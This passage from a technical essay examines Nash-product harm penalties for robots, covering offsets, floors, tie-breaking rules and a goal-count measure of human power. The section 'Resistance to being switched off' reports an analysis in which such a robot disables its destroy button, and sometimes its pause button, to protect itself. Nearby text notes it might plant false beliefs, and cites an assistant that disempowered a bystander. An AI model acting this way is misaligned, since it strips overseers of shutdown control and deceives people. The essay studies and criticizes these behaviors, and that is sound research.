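Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, offers a more limited defense. An extra year of life is worth more in good living conditions, so it can reasonably add less to a very poor country's score. Priority for poor countries should enter later, when the countries' scores are combined into an assessment of the world. Fleurbaey also finds the instability near zero less serious than critics suggest. With the other two scores at 0.5, a dimension's marginal weight stays below 3 until its own score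 falls below 0.02, though Zimbabwe's income score was about 0.01.

Fleurbaey's argument works for the parts of one life, since money is worth little to Ana if she has no time left to spend it. It doesn't carry over to several people, because a loss to Ana isn't smaller when Ben is ruined. The plain product counts it as smaller. Anand objects to the same feature in an inequality-adjusted version of the index, which does take geometric means across people. In that version, an extra year of schooling for a poor person adds less if a very rich person's income is lower.

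### When someone is at zero whatever the robot does

Fleurbaey recommends putting the zero at a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters. Such a level may exist within one life, but it causes trouble with several people when the robot can't prevent one of them from reaching it. Suppose the zero point is death and the robot can't save Ben. Every route then has a product of 0, whether it leaves Ana with 10, 7 or nothing. The robot chooses by task reward alone, as if α₂ were 0, and would do the same if there were 98 other bystanders besides Ana.

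Anand shows the same effect with the development index. A country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 has an index of 0. If the first score rises to 0.8, the index is still 0, though the average of the three scores goes from 0.3 to 0.4.

An accident can put someone at zero partway through a task. If the robot ruins Ben in its first minute and can't undo the damage, the product at the end will be 0 whatever the robot does next, so it has no further reason to be careful with anyone.

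With the logarithm, every route scores minus infinity. Adding a task reward still gives minus infinity, so the robot can't choose the route that is best for its task. Many learning algorithms also measure their errors by subtracting one estimated return from another, and minus infinity minus itself is undefined. The designer also can't rely on the proof by Alamdari and colleagues that an optimal robot finishes, because the proof requires finishing to have a finite return. Here finishing returns minus infinity, so a robot that can wait without a penalty will never finish.

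Real data often include people at zero. Anand found people with no income in a Malaysian survey, and a single such person makes the geometric mean of everyone's income zero. UNDP avoids this problem for schooling by adding one year to every person's figure before computing inequality, though this kind of offset has its own drawbacks.

### When zero is only a possibility

A route may also carry some risk of leaving a person at zero. The product and its logarithm treat such risks very differently:

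| Prospect for Ana and Ben | Expected product | Product of expected values | Expected logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 10 for certain | 100 | 100 | 4.61 |
| The same, with a one-in-a-million chance that Ben ends at 0 | 99.9999 | 99.9999 | −∞ |
| The same, with a 10% chance that Ben ends at 0 | 90 | 90 | −∞ |
| The same, with a 10% chance that both end at 0 | 90 | 81 | −∞ |
| Both at 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0 |

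A robot that maximizes the expected logarithm would accept almost any certain loss to avoid the smallest risk of a zero. It would leave Ana and Ben with 0.001 each rather than take a one-in-a-million chance of leaving Ben with nothing. If every route carries some such risk, they all score minus infinity, and the robot again has no basis for choosing. This is normally the case when zero is set at death, because Ben could have a fatal heart attack during any task or while the robot does nothing.

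A robot that learns by trial and error may not detect a small risk of leaving someone at zero. If a route carries a one-in-a-million risk of such an accident, the robot has a 99.9 percent chance of never seeing one in 1,000 trials, and its average logarithm for the route then won't reflect the danger. If the accident happens once, the average becomes minus infinity and stays there however many safe trials follow.

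The expected product has the opposite fault. A 10 percent chance of reducing Ben's value to zero lowers the expected product by 10 percent, the same as taking a tenth of his value for certain. The robot would therefore take that risk to spare Ana a certain loss of more than a tenth of her value.

Maximizing the expected product also favors concentrating everyone's risk in a single event. Suppose 100 people will each keep everything they have unless an accident leaves them with nothing. K is 1 if nobody has an accident and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that nobody has one. Under one plan, each person runs an independent 1 percent risk, and the expected value of K is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Under a second plan, there is a 50 percent chance that all 100 lose everything, and the expected value of K is 0.5. The robot chooses the second plan, which ruins 50 people on average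 instead of 1.

Averaging each person's share before multiplying corrects this. The first plan still scores 0.37, but the second scores 0.5¹⁰⁰, which is less than a trillionth of a trillionth. However, a policy's score is then no longer the average of its outcomes' scores, so the designer has to modify any standard reinforcement learning algorithm before using it. Multiplying first can also be hard. Fan and colleagues prove that even approximately maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable when each user's rewards add up over a whole run. The considerate reward avoids this problem because F depends only on the terminal state.

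The considerate reward takes averages both before and after F is computed, so the same accident can count differently depending on whether it happens before or after the robot finishes.

Suppose a kitchen robot can either walk away from a hot pan or stay and cool it. Walking away leaves a 1 percent chance of a later fire that would put Ben at zero. Staying carries a one-in-a-million chance of such a fire while the robot works. If it walks away, Ben's expected share is 0.99, and ln K falls by 0.01. If it stays, the expected value of ln K is minus infinity. A robot using the logarithm therefore walks away, though this makes a fire 10,000 times as likely. A robot using K itself compares a loss of 0.01 with a loss of 0.000001, and it stays as long as the extra work reduces its task reward only slightly.

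### Checking for unavoidable zeros

Before running the robot, a designer can look for bystanders who are at zero under every action. For a short list of routes, the designer can find the highest value in each person's column. For a learning robot, the designer can solve the task once per bystander, with that person's value as the only reward. If the best achievable value is no higher than the person's zero point, the product can't guide the robot while it includes that person.

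The product can be 0 under every policy even if everyone passes this test. If the robot can leave Ana and Ben only with (10, 0) or (0, 10), each can be above zero, but not both at once. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020), a paper on fair division, includes a similar case in which two people want the same item and nothing else, so every division leaves one of them with nothing of value. The designer should therefore also compute the highest product that any policy can reach, and add a tie-breaking rule if it is 0.

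The highest achievable K is useful to know even when it is positive. If it is 0.01, the robot's actions can change the penalty by at most 0.01 × α₂, so setting α₂ to 100 restrains the robot no more than setting it to 1 would if everyone could keep everything. The highest achievable K can also fall during a task, so the designer should have the robot recompute it after any accident and stop if it has reached 0.

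## Offsets, floors and tie-breaking rules

According to *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, no continuous, scale-invariant ranking satisfies the strong Pareto principle once values can be zero. A designer who wants the product to handle people at zero therefore has to give up continuity, scale invariance or strong Pareto.

A continuous ranking that follows the Nash product whenever everyone is above zero must violate strong Pareto when someone is at zero. Suppose Ana has 10 and Ben has a tiny amount ε. If ε is small enough, their product of 10ε is below that of (0.001, 0.001), so by continuity (10, 0) ranks no higher than (0.001, 0.001). The same argument applies to any outcome where both are above zero, however close to (0, 0). By continuity again, (10, 0) ranks no higher than (0, 0), but strong Pareto requires it to rank higher because Ana is better off and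 Ben is no worse off.

Strong Pareto, scale invariance and continuity conflict when utilities can be zero. The plain product gives up strong Pareto, so it can tie two outcomes at zero even when one is better for someone and worse for no one. The usual repairs give up scale invariance or continuity instead. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) avoids the conflict by defining scale invariance only for positive utilities, but a robot may leave someone with zero utility.

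### The same constant for everyone

The simplest repair adds an offset, a positive constant c, to every factor. With zero points at 0, the scores are:

| Offset c | Route A | Route B | Route C | Inaction | C as a share of inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 42 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 72 | 72 | 24 | 144 | 17% |
| 5 | 135 | 132 | 75 | 225 | 33% |
| 100 | 11,440 | 11,342 | 11,000 | 12,100 | 91% |

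Route A's score minus route B's is c − 2, so the robot takes A once c exceeds 2. Adding c to every factor is the same as lowering everyone's zero point by c, so a large offset, like a distant zero point, makes the product behave like the sum. The logarithm of one factor shows why this holds for any number of people:

ln(v + c) = ln c + v/c − v²/(2c²) + …

The first term is the same for every outcome. When c is much larger than the values, the second term outweighs the later ones, so the total over all bystanders ranks outcomes by the sum of the bystanders' values.

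A large offset also hides harm. Suppose c = 100 and the designer allows any route that scores at least 90 percent of what inaction scores. The robot could then take route C, which leaves Ben with nothing. Similarly, in Garg and colleagues' fair-division example, adding 100 to every utility makes envy look negligible.

The offset also makes the choice depend on units. With c = 5, the product is 135 for A and 132 for B, so the robot chooses A. If the designer multiplies Ben's values by 10 and leaves the offset at 5, the products become 675 for A and 780 for B, and the robot chooses B.

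Economists meet this problem when they take logarithms of data that include zeros, such as earnings. Benatia, Bellégo and Pape (2022), in *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models*, surveyed articles in the *American Economic Review* and found that about half of those that ran into zeros this way added a constant. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, point out that changing the constant is equivalent to changing the units, because

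ln(1 + a·v) = ln a + ln(1/a + v).

Measuring Ben's value in units a hundredth the size therefore affects the ranking in the same way as dividing his offset by 100. With an offset of 1, halving his value from 10 to 5 lowers the logarithm of the score by 0.61, and reducing it to zero lowers the logarithm by 2.40. In the smaller units, with the offset still at 1, the figures are 0.69 and 6.91. The change of units slightly increases the penalty for halving his value, but almost triples the penalty for reducing it to zero.

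Chen and Roth prove that if a policy changes how many people are at zero, a researcher can make its estimated average effect any size by choosing the units. They also took ten published papers that used a similar transformation, multiplied the outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents, and reran the analyses. The estimated effect changed by more than 100 percent in five of the ten.

### An offset in each person's own units

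A designer can avoid this by making each person's offset proportional to some range on that person's scale. Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, do this for public projects such as a school or a library. Their "smooth Nash welfare" is the sum of ln(ℓ + u) over all people, where u is a person's utility, scaled so that their favorite single project has a value of 1. In the original units, the offset is ℓ times the value of that project, so it changes in proportion to the person's scale.

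Kell and Sun (2022), in *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations*, interpret the offset as giving each person a copy, or part of a copy, of their favorite item before the division starts. When everyone starts with a full copy, their algorithm is guaranteed to come within about 6 percent of the best possible smoothed score. The guarantee weakens as the copy shrinks, and there is none in the limit where the offset is zero.

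The offset can change which outcome wins, as an example from Fain and colleagues shows. Suppose a town of twenty residents votes on ten yes-or-no issues. Ten residents each care about a different single issue and get 1 if the answer to it is yes. The other ten get 1 from every no and 0.1 from every yes. All twenty residents get 1 if every answer is yes, but if every answer is no, the first ten get 0 and the other ten get 10 each.

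The plain Nash product requires ten yeses, because a single no would leave someone with nothing. With ℓ = 1, each pair of residents, one from each group, contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the product if every answer is yes and 1 × 11 = 11 if every answer is no, so the smoothed rule selects ten noes. Fain and colleagues argue that this is fairer, because half the population agrees on what it wants and the other half does not.

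The result depends on which range the designer uses. If the offset is the most each person could get in total, rather than from one project, it is 1 for the first group and 10 for the second. Each pair then contributes 2 × 11 = 22 under ten yeses and 1 × 20 = 20 under ten noes, so ten yeses score higher.

For a harm penalty, the obvious range is the distance from a person's zero point to their baseline, which the kept share already uses as its denominator. A designer can add an offset ε to each kept share k and then divide by 1 + ε:

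(k + ε) / (1 + ε).

The division keeps the factor at 1 for anyone the robot doesn't harm. Without it, each unaffected bystander would multiply the score by 1 + ε. Benatia and colleagues use the same device in regression, where they take the logarithm of a weighted average of each outcome and its predicted mean. Changing the units rescales both the outcome and the mean, so the estimated percentage effects stay the same.

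With this offset, the robot switches from B to A when ε exceeds 0.2, whatever units the designer uses for Ben. The impossibility result still holds, because it covers rankings that use only people's values and zero points, not their baselines.

With an offset, a mistake in Ben's baseline can change the ranking of routes A and B. Under the plain product, the mistake rescales his share by the same factor on both routes, so the ranking stays the same as long as he is below the baseline. Suppose the offset ε is 0.15, which is 1.5 units for each person. B then wins by 63.75 to 63.25, before dividing by the shares' common denominators. If the designer wrongly puts Ben's baseline at 20, his offset becomes 3 units and A wins by 80.5 to 76.5.

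Basing the offset on the range between the best and worst outcomes the robot can cause would be worse, because the offset would change whenever the robot gained or lost an extreme option.

### The price of ruin

An offset puts a finite price on ruin. The table expresses that price as the number of people who would each have to lose a tenth of what they had above zero to lower the score as much as one person's ruin:

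| Offset on kept shares | People losing 10% who equal one ruin |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 131 |
| 0.01 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 25 |
| 1 | 13.5 |
| Very large (the sum) | 10 |

These figures are ln((1 + ε)/ε), the penalty for one ruin, divided by ln((1 + ε)/(0.9 + ε)), the penalty for one 10 percent loss. A designer can therefore decide how bad ruin is and calculate the offset from that. Chen and Roth give similar advice to researchers who want a measure that gives more weight to gains to the poor. They suggest stating directly what percentage change among people above zero a move from 0 to 1 is worth, instead of leaving that to depend on the units.

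Each tenfold cut in the offset raises the penalty for ruining one person by only as much as about 22 more people losing a tenth. A designer who thinks one ruin is as bad as 1,000 people losing a tenth would need an offset of about 10⁻⁴⁶. More than half of the penalty for ruining Ben would then depend on whether he keeps nothing or a hundred-billion-billionth of what he had, a difference that no robot could measure and that would not matter to him.

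A moderate offset solves several problems of the plain logarithm. If Ben is ruined on every route, his term is the same for each, so the robot can still compare their effects on Ana. Small risks also no longer outweigh everything else. The kitchen robot in the last section walked away from a hot pan because staying carried a one-in-a-million risk of an infinite penalty. With ε = 0.1, that risk adds 0.0000024 to the penalty, while walking away adds 0.009, so the robot stays unless the extra work reduces its task reward too much.

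The offset also limits the damage from estimation errors. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Vuong and Luo, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only how that action turns out for each person. The learner's shortfall is the gap between its total score and that of the best fixed strategy. If the score is the geometric mean for N people, the shortfall over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^((N−1)/N), up to a constant. For the plain product, known algorithms keep the shortfall to about √T.

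With ten people, halving the average shortfall per round takes about 1,000 times as many rounds under the geometric mean, but only 4 times as many under the product. Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to the slope of the geometric mean, which grows without limit as someone's value approaches zero. An offset caps the slope, so with ε = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in Ben's share changes the logarithm of the score by at most about 0.1.

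### Counting who stays above zero

In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) add a tie-breaking rule to the Nash product for dividing indivisible goods, such as the furniture in an inheritance. If every division would leave someone with nothing of value, the product is zero for all of them. The rule then finds the largest group of people who can all receive something they value and maximizes the product within that group, while everyone else gets nothing.

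If a robot can't save Ben, the rule drops him from the product and chooses the best route for Ana. If the robot could save both, it would have to, however little that left them.

The rule is less harsh in fair division than it sounds. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that anyone it leaves out puts a positive value on fewer goods than there are people. If such a person divided the goods into one bundle per person and chose last, they could not guarantee themselves anything, because at least one bundle would be worthless to them. But a bystander whom a robot leaves out may have had a great deal to lose.

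There may also be several largest groups. The paper's fairness guarantees hold whichever group the rule picks, so the paper can leave that choice open. But if a robot can leave Ana and Ben only with (10, 0) or (0, 9), the choice of group decides which of them is ruined. Comparing 10 with 9 doesn't help, because halving the numbers on Ana's scale would reverse the answer.

*Nash social welfare orderings* (2001) describes scale-invariant rankings that can settle such cases with a fixed order among patterns of signs, but for Ana and Ben this would mean always putting the same person first. Comparing kept shares, the fraction each person would keep, avoids this. If both would keep everything, though, the designer still needs a lottery or some other way to break the tie.

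The rule first counts the people above zero, so its choice can change abruptly when one person's share reaches zero. Suppose one of 100 bystanders is already dead. The robot can leave 98 of the others with everything they had and Ben with nothing, or leave all 99 with a millionth of what they had. The rule chooses the second option because it leaves 99 people above zero rather than 98. If Ben's share in the second option fell from a millionth to exactly zero, the rule would choose the first.

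Such a jump does little harm when zeros are exact. Caragiannis and colleagues designed their rule for Spliddit, a website where users divide 1,000 points among the items, so a zero means the user gave an item no points. They also consider cases where every division leaves someone with nothing highly unlikely in practice.

A robot can only estimate how well each person will do. Suppose Ben's true value is 0 on two routes, and Ana does much better on the first. If the robot's two estimates for Ben are independent and each is equally likely to be above or below zero, there is a one-in-four chance that only the second route's estimate is above zero. The robot then takes that route, however much Ana loses. Counting only people who keep at least 5 percent would prevent some of these errors, but the jump would move to 5 percent, and errors around that level would have the same effect.

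The designer also needs a number to weigh against the task reward. With kept shares, the designer can add the number of people above zero to the product of their shares. The product never exceeds 1, so it can't outweigh a difference of one person in the count. Inaction scores 3, route B 2.42, route A 2.40 and route C 2. If Ben is at zero on every route, cutting Ana's share from 1 to 0.7 still lowers the score by 0.3.

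### A floor under each person

Under any offset, enough small losses to other people outweigh one person's ruin. Some designers will want to rule that out, but *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) proves that no ranking can meet all three of these conditions: in general, a large enough number of small gains outweighs one person's loss; in at least some cases, no number of small gains outweighs a loss to someone very badly off; and an outcome ranks higher whenever everyone is better off.

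The designer can protect each person by setting a hard floor, which is a minimum kept share. The robot discards every route that takes someone below the floor and ranks the rest by their product. With a floor of 0.3, routes A and B both pass, and the robot prefers B by 0.42 to 0.40. With a floor of 0.5, only B passes. With a floor of 0.65, none of the three routes passes.

The floor should be above the zero point. If the designer measures the product from the floor rather than the zero point, people just above the floor get the same extreme weights as people just above zero in the plain product. With a floor of 0.3, route B would then beat route A by 0.12 to 0.07, a much larger margin than before.

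If no route meets the floor but inaction does, the robot should do nothing and ask a person. If inaction fails too, because someone is already hurt or stopping halfway is dangerous, the robot needs a rule for choosing among bad outcomes. Maximizing the number of people who meet the floor is a poor rule, because it encourages the robot to sacrifice whoever is furthest below it. With a floor of 0.5, the robot would prefer shares of (0.5, 0) to (0.45, 0.45).

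A better model comes from sufficientarianism, the ethical view that bringing people up to an adequate level comes first. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*, describes a version that first compares the total well-being of people below a poverty line and uses everyone's total only to break ties. For the first comparison, a robot should add up shortfalls below the line rather than levels of well-being, because lifting someone over the line would remove their well-being from that total and could look like a loss.

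Combined with kept shares and the product, this gives a complete rule:

1. For each route, add up how far each person's share falls below the floor.
2. Keep the routes with the smallest total.
3. Among those, choose the one with the highest product of shares, counting anyone below the floor as if they were at it.

The product in the third step can't be zero, because every factor is at least as large as the floor. If Ben is at zero on every route, his shortfall is the same on each, so the robot compares the routes by their effects on everyone else. With a floor of 0.65, the total shortfall is 0.25 on route A, 0.05 on route B and 0.65 on route C, so the robot takes B. At a floor of 0.9, A and B tie with 0.5 each. At a floor of 1, the total shortfall equals the total loss, and the robot takes A, which has a total of 0.6 against 0.7 for B. A very high floor therefore makes the robot rank routes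 by the sum of the losses, as a very large offset does.

Sakamoto notes that rules with a poverty line violate the traditional scale invariance requirement, but considers it badly formulated. Incomes of 100 and 500 yen are the same as incomes of 1 and 5 dollars at an exchange rate of 100 yen to the dollar. If the currency is specified, the poverty line can be converted too, and the rule gives the same answer in both currencies. Setting the floor as a kept share does this conversion separately for each person.

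This rule also has a jump, because the smallest difference in shortfall overrides any difference in the product. A designer can remove the jump by putting a price P on shortfalls. Each person then contributes

ln(max(k, f)) − P · max(f − k, 0),

where f is the floor. With f = 0.5 and P = 210, one person's ruin costs as much as about 1,000 people losing a tenth, the price that would have required an offset of 10⁻⁴⁶. The charge now builds up evenly between the floor and zero. Dropping from a share of 0.5 to 0.49 costs 2.1, about as much as 20 people losing a tenth, and the next hundredth costs the same. An estimation error of 0.01 can't change the score by more than that. The price is finite, however, so this version gives up absolute protection.

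With either version, the designer must decide whether the floor applies to expected or actual outcomes. Fan and colleagues' coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) meets a floor of 0.4 on expected values, although it always leaves someone with nothing. A floor that must hold in every possible outcome would rule out almost any action. A workable compromise is to limit how much the robot may raise each person's probability of falling below the floor, compared with inaction.

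The table compares the repairs. All of them use kept shares except the plain product and the common offset. "Units" means the units of one person's scale.

| Rule | Can a change of units change the ranking? | Does the ranking jump? | Can it rank routes if Ben is always at zero? | What outweighs one ruin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | No | No | No | Nothing that leaves everyone above zero |
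| Common offset | Yes | No | Yes | Enough small losses, depending on units |
| Offset on kept shares | No | No | Yes | 25 people losing 10%, if ε = 0.1 |
| Number above zero, then product | No | At zero | Yes | Nothing that leaves everyone above zero |
| Floor, smallest shortfall first | No | At the floor | Yes | Nothing that leaves everyone at or above the floor |
| Floor with a price on shortfalls | No | No | Yes | About 1,000 people losing 10%, if f = 0.5 and P = 210 |

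## A measure with a built-in zero: how many goals a person can still reach

Offsets and floors repair a product of utilities, but somebody still has to choose the utilities' units and zeros. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) avoids utilities. Its robot tries to maintain and increase people's power, defined as their ability to reach a wide range of goals. The robot needs a list of goals each person might have, a model of how the person would pursue each one, and a model of how the world would respond. It is not given people's actual goals and does not try to infer them.

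### From chances to a count of goals

A goal is a set of states, namely those in which the goal holds. A person's capability C for a goal is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise,

C now = γ × (expected C at the next step),

where γ is the discount factor. C is therefore the chance that the person would reach the goal if they tried, reduced for delay. With γ = 0.9, a goal that Ben would certainly reach in two steps has a C of 0.81. If he had only an even chance of reaching it then, C would be 0.405.

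A person's individual power I is

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals on the list).

The exponent ζ is above 1, which makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, and ignoring delay, two certain options add up to 2, while four options that each work half the time add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1. The sum inside the logarithm is an effective number of reachable goals, or goal count for short. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has a goal count of k and a power of log₂ k bits, so each doubling of the count adds one bit.

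Two of the paper's axioms fix the zero. The first makes C zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, so the designer doesn't have to choose a zero point on anyone's utility scale. The second requires every possible state to belong to at least one goal on each person's list, so in any state each person has at least one goal that already holds, and its C is 1. Everyone's goal count is therefore at least 1, and I is never negative.

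If Ben dies, his goal count is still at least 1, because some goal on his list includes the resulting state of the world. So a product of goal counts can't be zero, and if Ben's count is 1 on every route, the robot can still compare the routes by what they do to Ana. The second axiom works like an offset of one goal, since whatever is already the case counts as something the person has achieved, even if nobody would want it.

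Without that axiom, the trouble near zero returns. The 2025 version of the theory, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, required only that every possible course of events fulfill some goal. A person who ends up in one of 1,000 equally likely outcomes, whatever they do, then has a goal count of 1,000 × (1/1,000)², or 0.001. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) assumes that no goal holds at the start. All of a person's capabilities can then be zero, in which case I is minus infinity and the product of goal counts is zero.

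### Combining people's power

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual powers into an aggregate,

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people),

where ξ is a positive number that the designer chooses. If x is a person's goal count, 2^(−ξI) is the same as x^(−ξ), so a higher P means a smaller sum of x^(−ξ). With ξ = 1, this is the sum of the reciprocals of people's goal counts.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's numbers in the running example are goal counts. Route C then leaves Ben with 1 instead of 0:

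| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Product | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 4 | 40 | 1.51 | 5.91 |
| Route B | 7 | 6 | 42 | 1.69 | 7.05 |
| Route C | 10 | 1 | 10 | −0.14 | −0.001 |
| Inaction | 10 | 10 | 100 | 2.32 | 8.97 |

P can be negative even though no individual's power is. Further formulas combine P over future times and possible outcomes into a long-term score for each action. The robot favors actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

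The form of P comes from axioms much like Moulin's. Here the ranking must stay the same when every chance of reaching a goal shrinks by the same factor, and the same three kinds of function remain: positive powers of the goal count, its logarithm, and negative powers with a minus sign. Either of two further axioms rules out the logarithm, and with it the Nash product:

- Inequality aversion: moving bits of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, makes the outcome better.
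- Limited trade-off: some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to another who started with the same power.

The product violates both. Moving one bit from Ana to Ben halves her count and doubles his, so (8, 2) becomes (4, 4) and the product stays at 16. A large enough gain for Ana also restores the product after any loss that leaves Ben's count above zero. Going from (8, 2) to (4, 4) lowers the sum of reciprocals from 0.625 to 0.5, so P rises.

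### How the product appears as ξ shrinks

The Nash product is nevertheless the limiting case, as it was for Moulin's powers. For small ξ,

x^(−ξ) = e^(−ξ ln x) ≈ 1 − ξ ln x.

Adding this up over n people gives about n − ξ × ln(product of goal counts). Since n is the same for every outcome, when ξ is small enough, the outcome with the larger product has the smaller sum and the higher P. As ξ grows, the term for the person with the lowest goal count outweighs the rest, and the ranking approaches a ranking by that count alone.

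Route B has a higher P than route A for every positive ξ. If B leaves Ana with 6 instead of 7, A has the higher product and B has the higher minimum. P then ranks the routes as the product does when ξ is below about 0.5, and as the minimum does when ξ is above that.

The 2025 version sets ξ to 1 and gives the example of a person who loses one of a large number of options. To make up for it, someone else with equally many options would have to gain at least two, and someone with twice as many would have to gain at least five. Under the product, these numbers are two and three. With ξ = 3, they are two and 17.

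### Protecting the last choice

Heitzig and Potham prove that when people have two options each, no gains to k of them can make up for reducing another person to one option, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 3, gains to as many as seven others cannot make up for one person's drop from two options to one. If eight people have two options each, each contributes 2⁻³ = 1/8 to the sum, for a total of 1. If one of them drops to a single option, that person alone contributes 1, and the other seven still contribute something however many options they gain, so the total rises above 1 and P falls. Under the plain product, the loss halves the score, and one other person going from two options to four makes up for it.

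The protection weakens quickly once there are more than seven others. Eight others make up for the loss if each goes from two options to five, and ten do if each gains one option. A designer who wants to protect one person's last choice against any gains to a million others needs a ξ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

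The formula doesn't treat a person's last choice specially. With ξ = 3, cutting one person from ten options to five also outweighs any gains to seven others who have ten each. But if the others start with fewer options, small gains can be enough to offset a loss. For example, raising one person from one option to two exactly offsets reducing another from two to one.

If a designer adds P to a task reward, the penalty for harming one person shrinks as the number of unaffected bystanders grows. With ξ = 3, reducing Ben from ten options to one lowers P by about 10 bits if he is the only bystander. If 1,000 unaffected people with ten options each are also present, P falls by 1 bit, and with 100,000 such people it falls by 0.014 bits. The outer logarithm causes this. Subtracting the sum of x^(−ξ) from the task reward instead gives the same penalty of 0.999 for Ben's loss in all three cases. Heitzig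 and Potham's robot has no task reward, but they suggest that another robot could use their measure as a constraint, taking only actions that are not expected to reduce aggregate power in the long run.

### Which goals count

C is a probability for everyone, so no person's numbers can grow without limit just because of their scale. Goal counts also give everyone a common unit, but whether one of Ana's goals is comparable to one of Ben's still depends on how the designer writes the goal lists.

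Suppose the designer divides Ben's goals twice as finely, so that "reach the kitchen" becomes "reach the stove" and "reach the sink". If he can reach each with certainty, his counts double to 8 on route A and 12 on route B. The product is still higher for B, by 84 to 80. But with ξ = 1, the sum of reciprocals is now smaller for A (0.225) than for B (0.226), so the robot switches to A. Ben gets the route that is worse for him because the finer division makes him look more powerful. The axioms require invariance only when everyone's chances shrink together, so P, unlike the product, can rank the routes differently when one person's scale changes.

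Dividing everyone's goals more finely raises the price of ruin. The table shows how many people would each have to lose a tenth of their options to lower the score as much as one person's fall to a single option:

| Rule | Everyone starts with 10 options | Everyone starts with 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 22 | 44 |
| ξ = 1 | 81 | 891 |
| ξ = 3 | about 2,700 | about 2.7 million |

Dividing goals more finely can also make a person look weaker. Suppose someone can certainly reach the kitchen but can't control whether the light there is on. Splitting that goal into "in the kitchen with the light on" and "in the kitchen with the light off" changes its contribution from 1 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

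Heitzig and Potham recognize that uneven lists of goals can distort the measure and invite manipulation. As one remedy, they consider treating every possible state as a goal, but then the robot's world model determines how goals are divided, and that model can also be too coarse or too fine. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot maximizing individual power can game the choice of goals, and they discuss this failure in a companion manuscript.

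Another axiom requires the measure to ignore what the goals are. Losing the ability to visit one's children then counts the same as losing access to one of several equally reachable corridors. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns what people want and weights the goals accordingly, but it must then infer preferences from behavior again.

### The model of human behavior

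The count also depends on how well the robot thinks people pursue their goals. Suppose it predicts that a person choosing between two options picks the one they want 88 percent of the time. Heitzig and Potham's formula for such choices then gives the same person a 60 percent chance of picking correctly among six options and a 28 percent chance among 20. With ζ = 2, six options count as about 2.1 and 20 options as about 1.6, so the robot would offer six. If it assumed that people never make mistakes, the 20 options would count as 20.

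This lets the robot account for confusion, which a plain list of options would miss. But a robot that rates someone's judgment as poor will withhold options from them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and goal lists, which would lead to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have. They call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach. They also expect that the robot may give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals.

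### Resistance to being switched off

The robot may also protect itself. Heitzig and Potham analyze a case with one person, a pause button and a button that destroys the robot. Each working button gives the person an extra choice, which raises their power. But pausing the robot removes its help temporarily, and destroying it removes that help permanently. They conclude that for most settings the robot disables the destroy button but keeps the pause button working, unless the person would pause it too often or depends on it too much.

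The second condition becomes strict as robots become more useful. Suppose the robot's help gives the person four times as many options as they would have alone. With little discounting, and with ξ and the parameter for inequality over time both set to 1, Heitzig and Potham's formulas imply that the robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects to be paused less than a third of the time. If its help multiplies the person's options by about 1,000, the limit is about 0.1 percent. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that disabling the button is undesirable, since the robot does so only when this increases their measure of human power. But that defense relies on the robot's models being right, and people are most likely to need the buttons when the models are wrong.

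### Evidence from experiments

The 2026 paper is theoretical, with empirical tests planned for a companion paper. No published experiment appears to test P with more than one person. The 2025 version includes a small simulation with one robot and one human, who is stuck behind a locked door. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal for the human. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because the simulation includes only one person, it can't show how the robot would trade one person's power against another's.

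The closest experiment with two people uses an older measure called empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence future states, measured in bits. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximize one user's empowerment in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. In 27 to 56 percent of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, it left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

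Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Since empowerment is logarithmic, this resembles maximizing a product. In the 106 layouts where the single-user assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. Across these layouts, the bystander's task reward rose and the user's fell.

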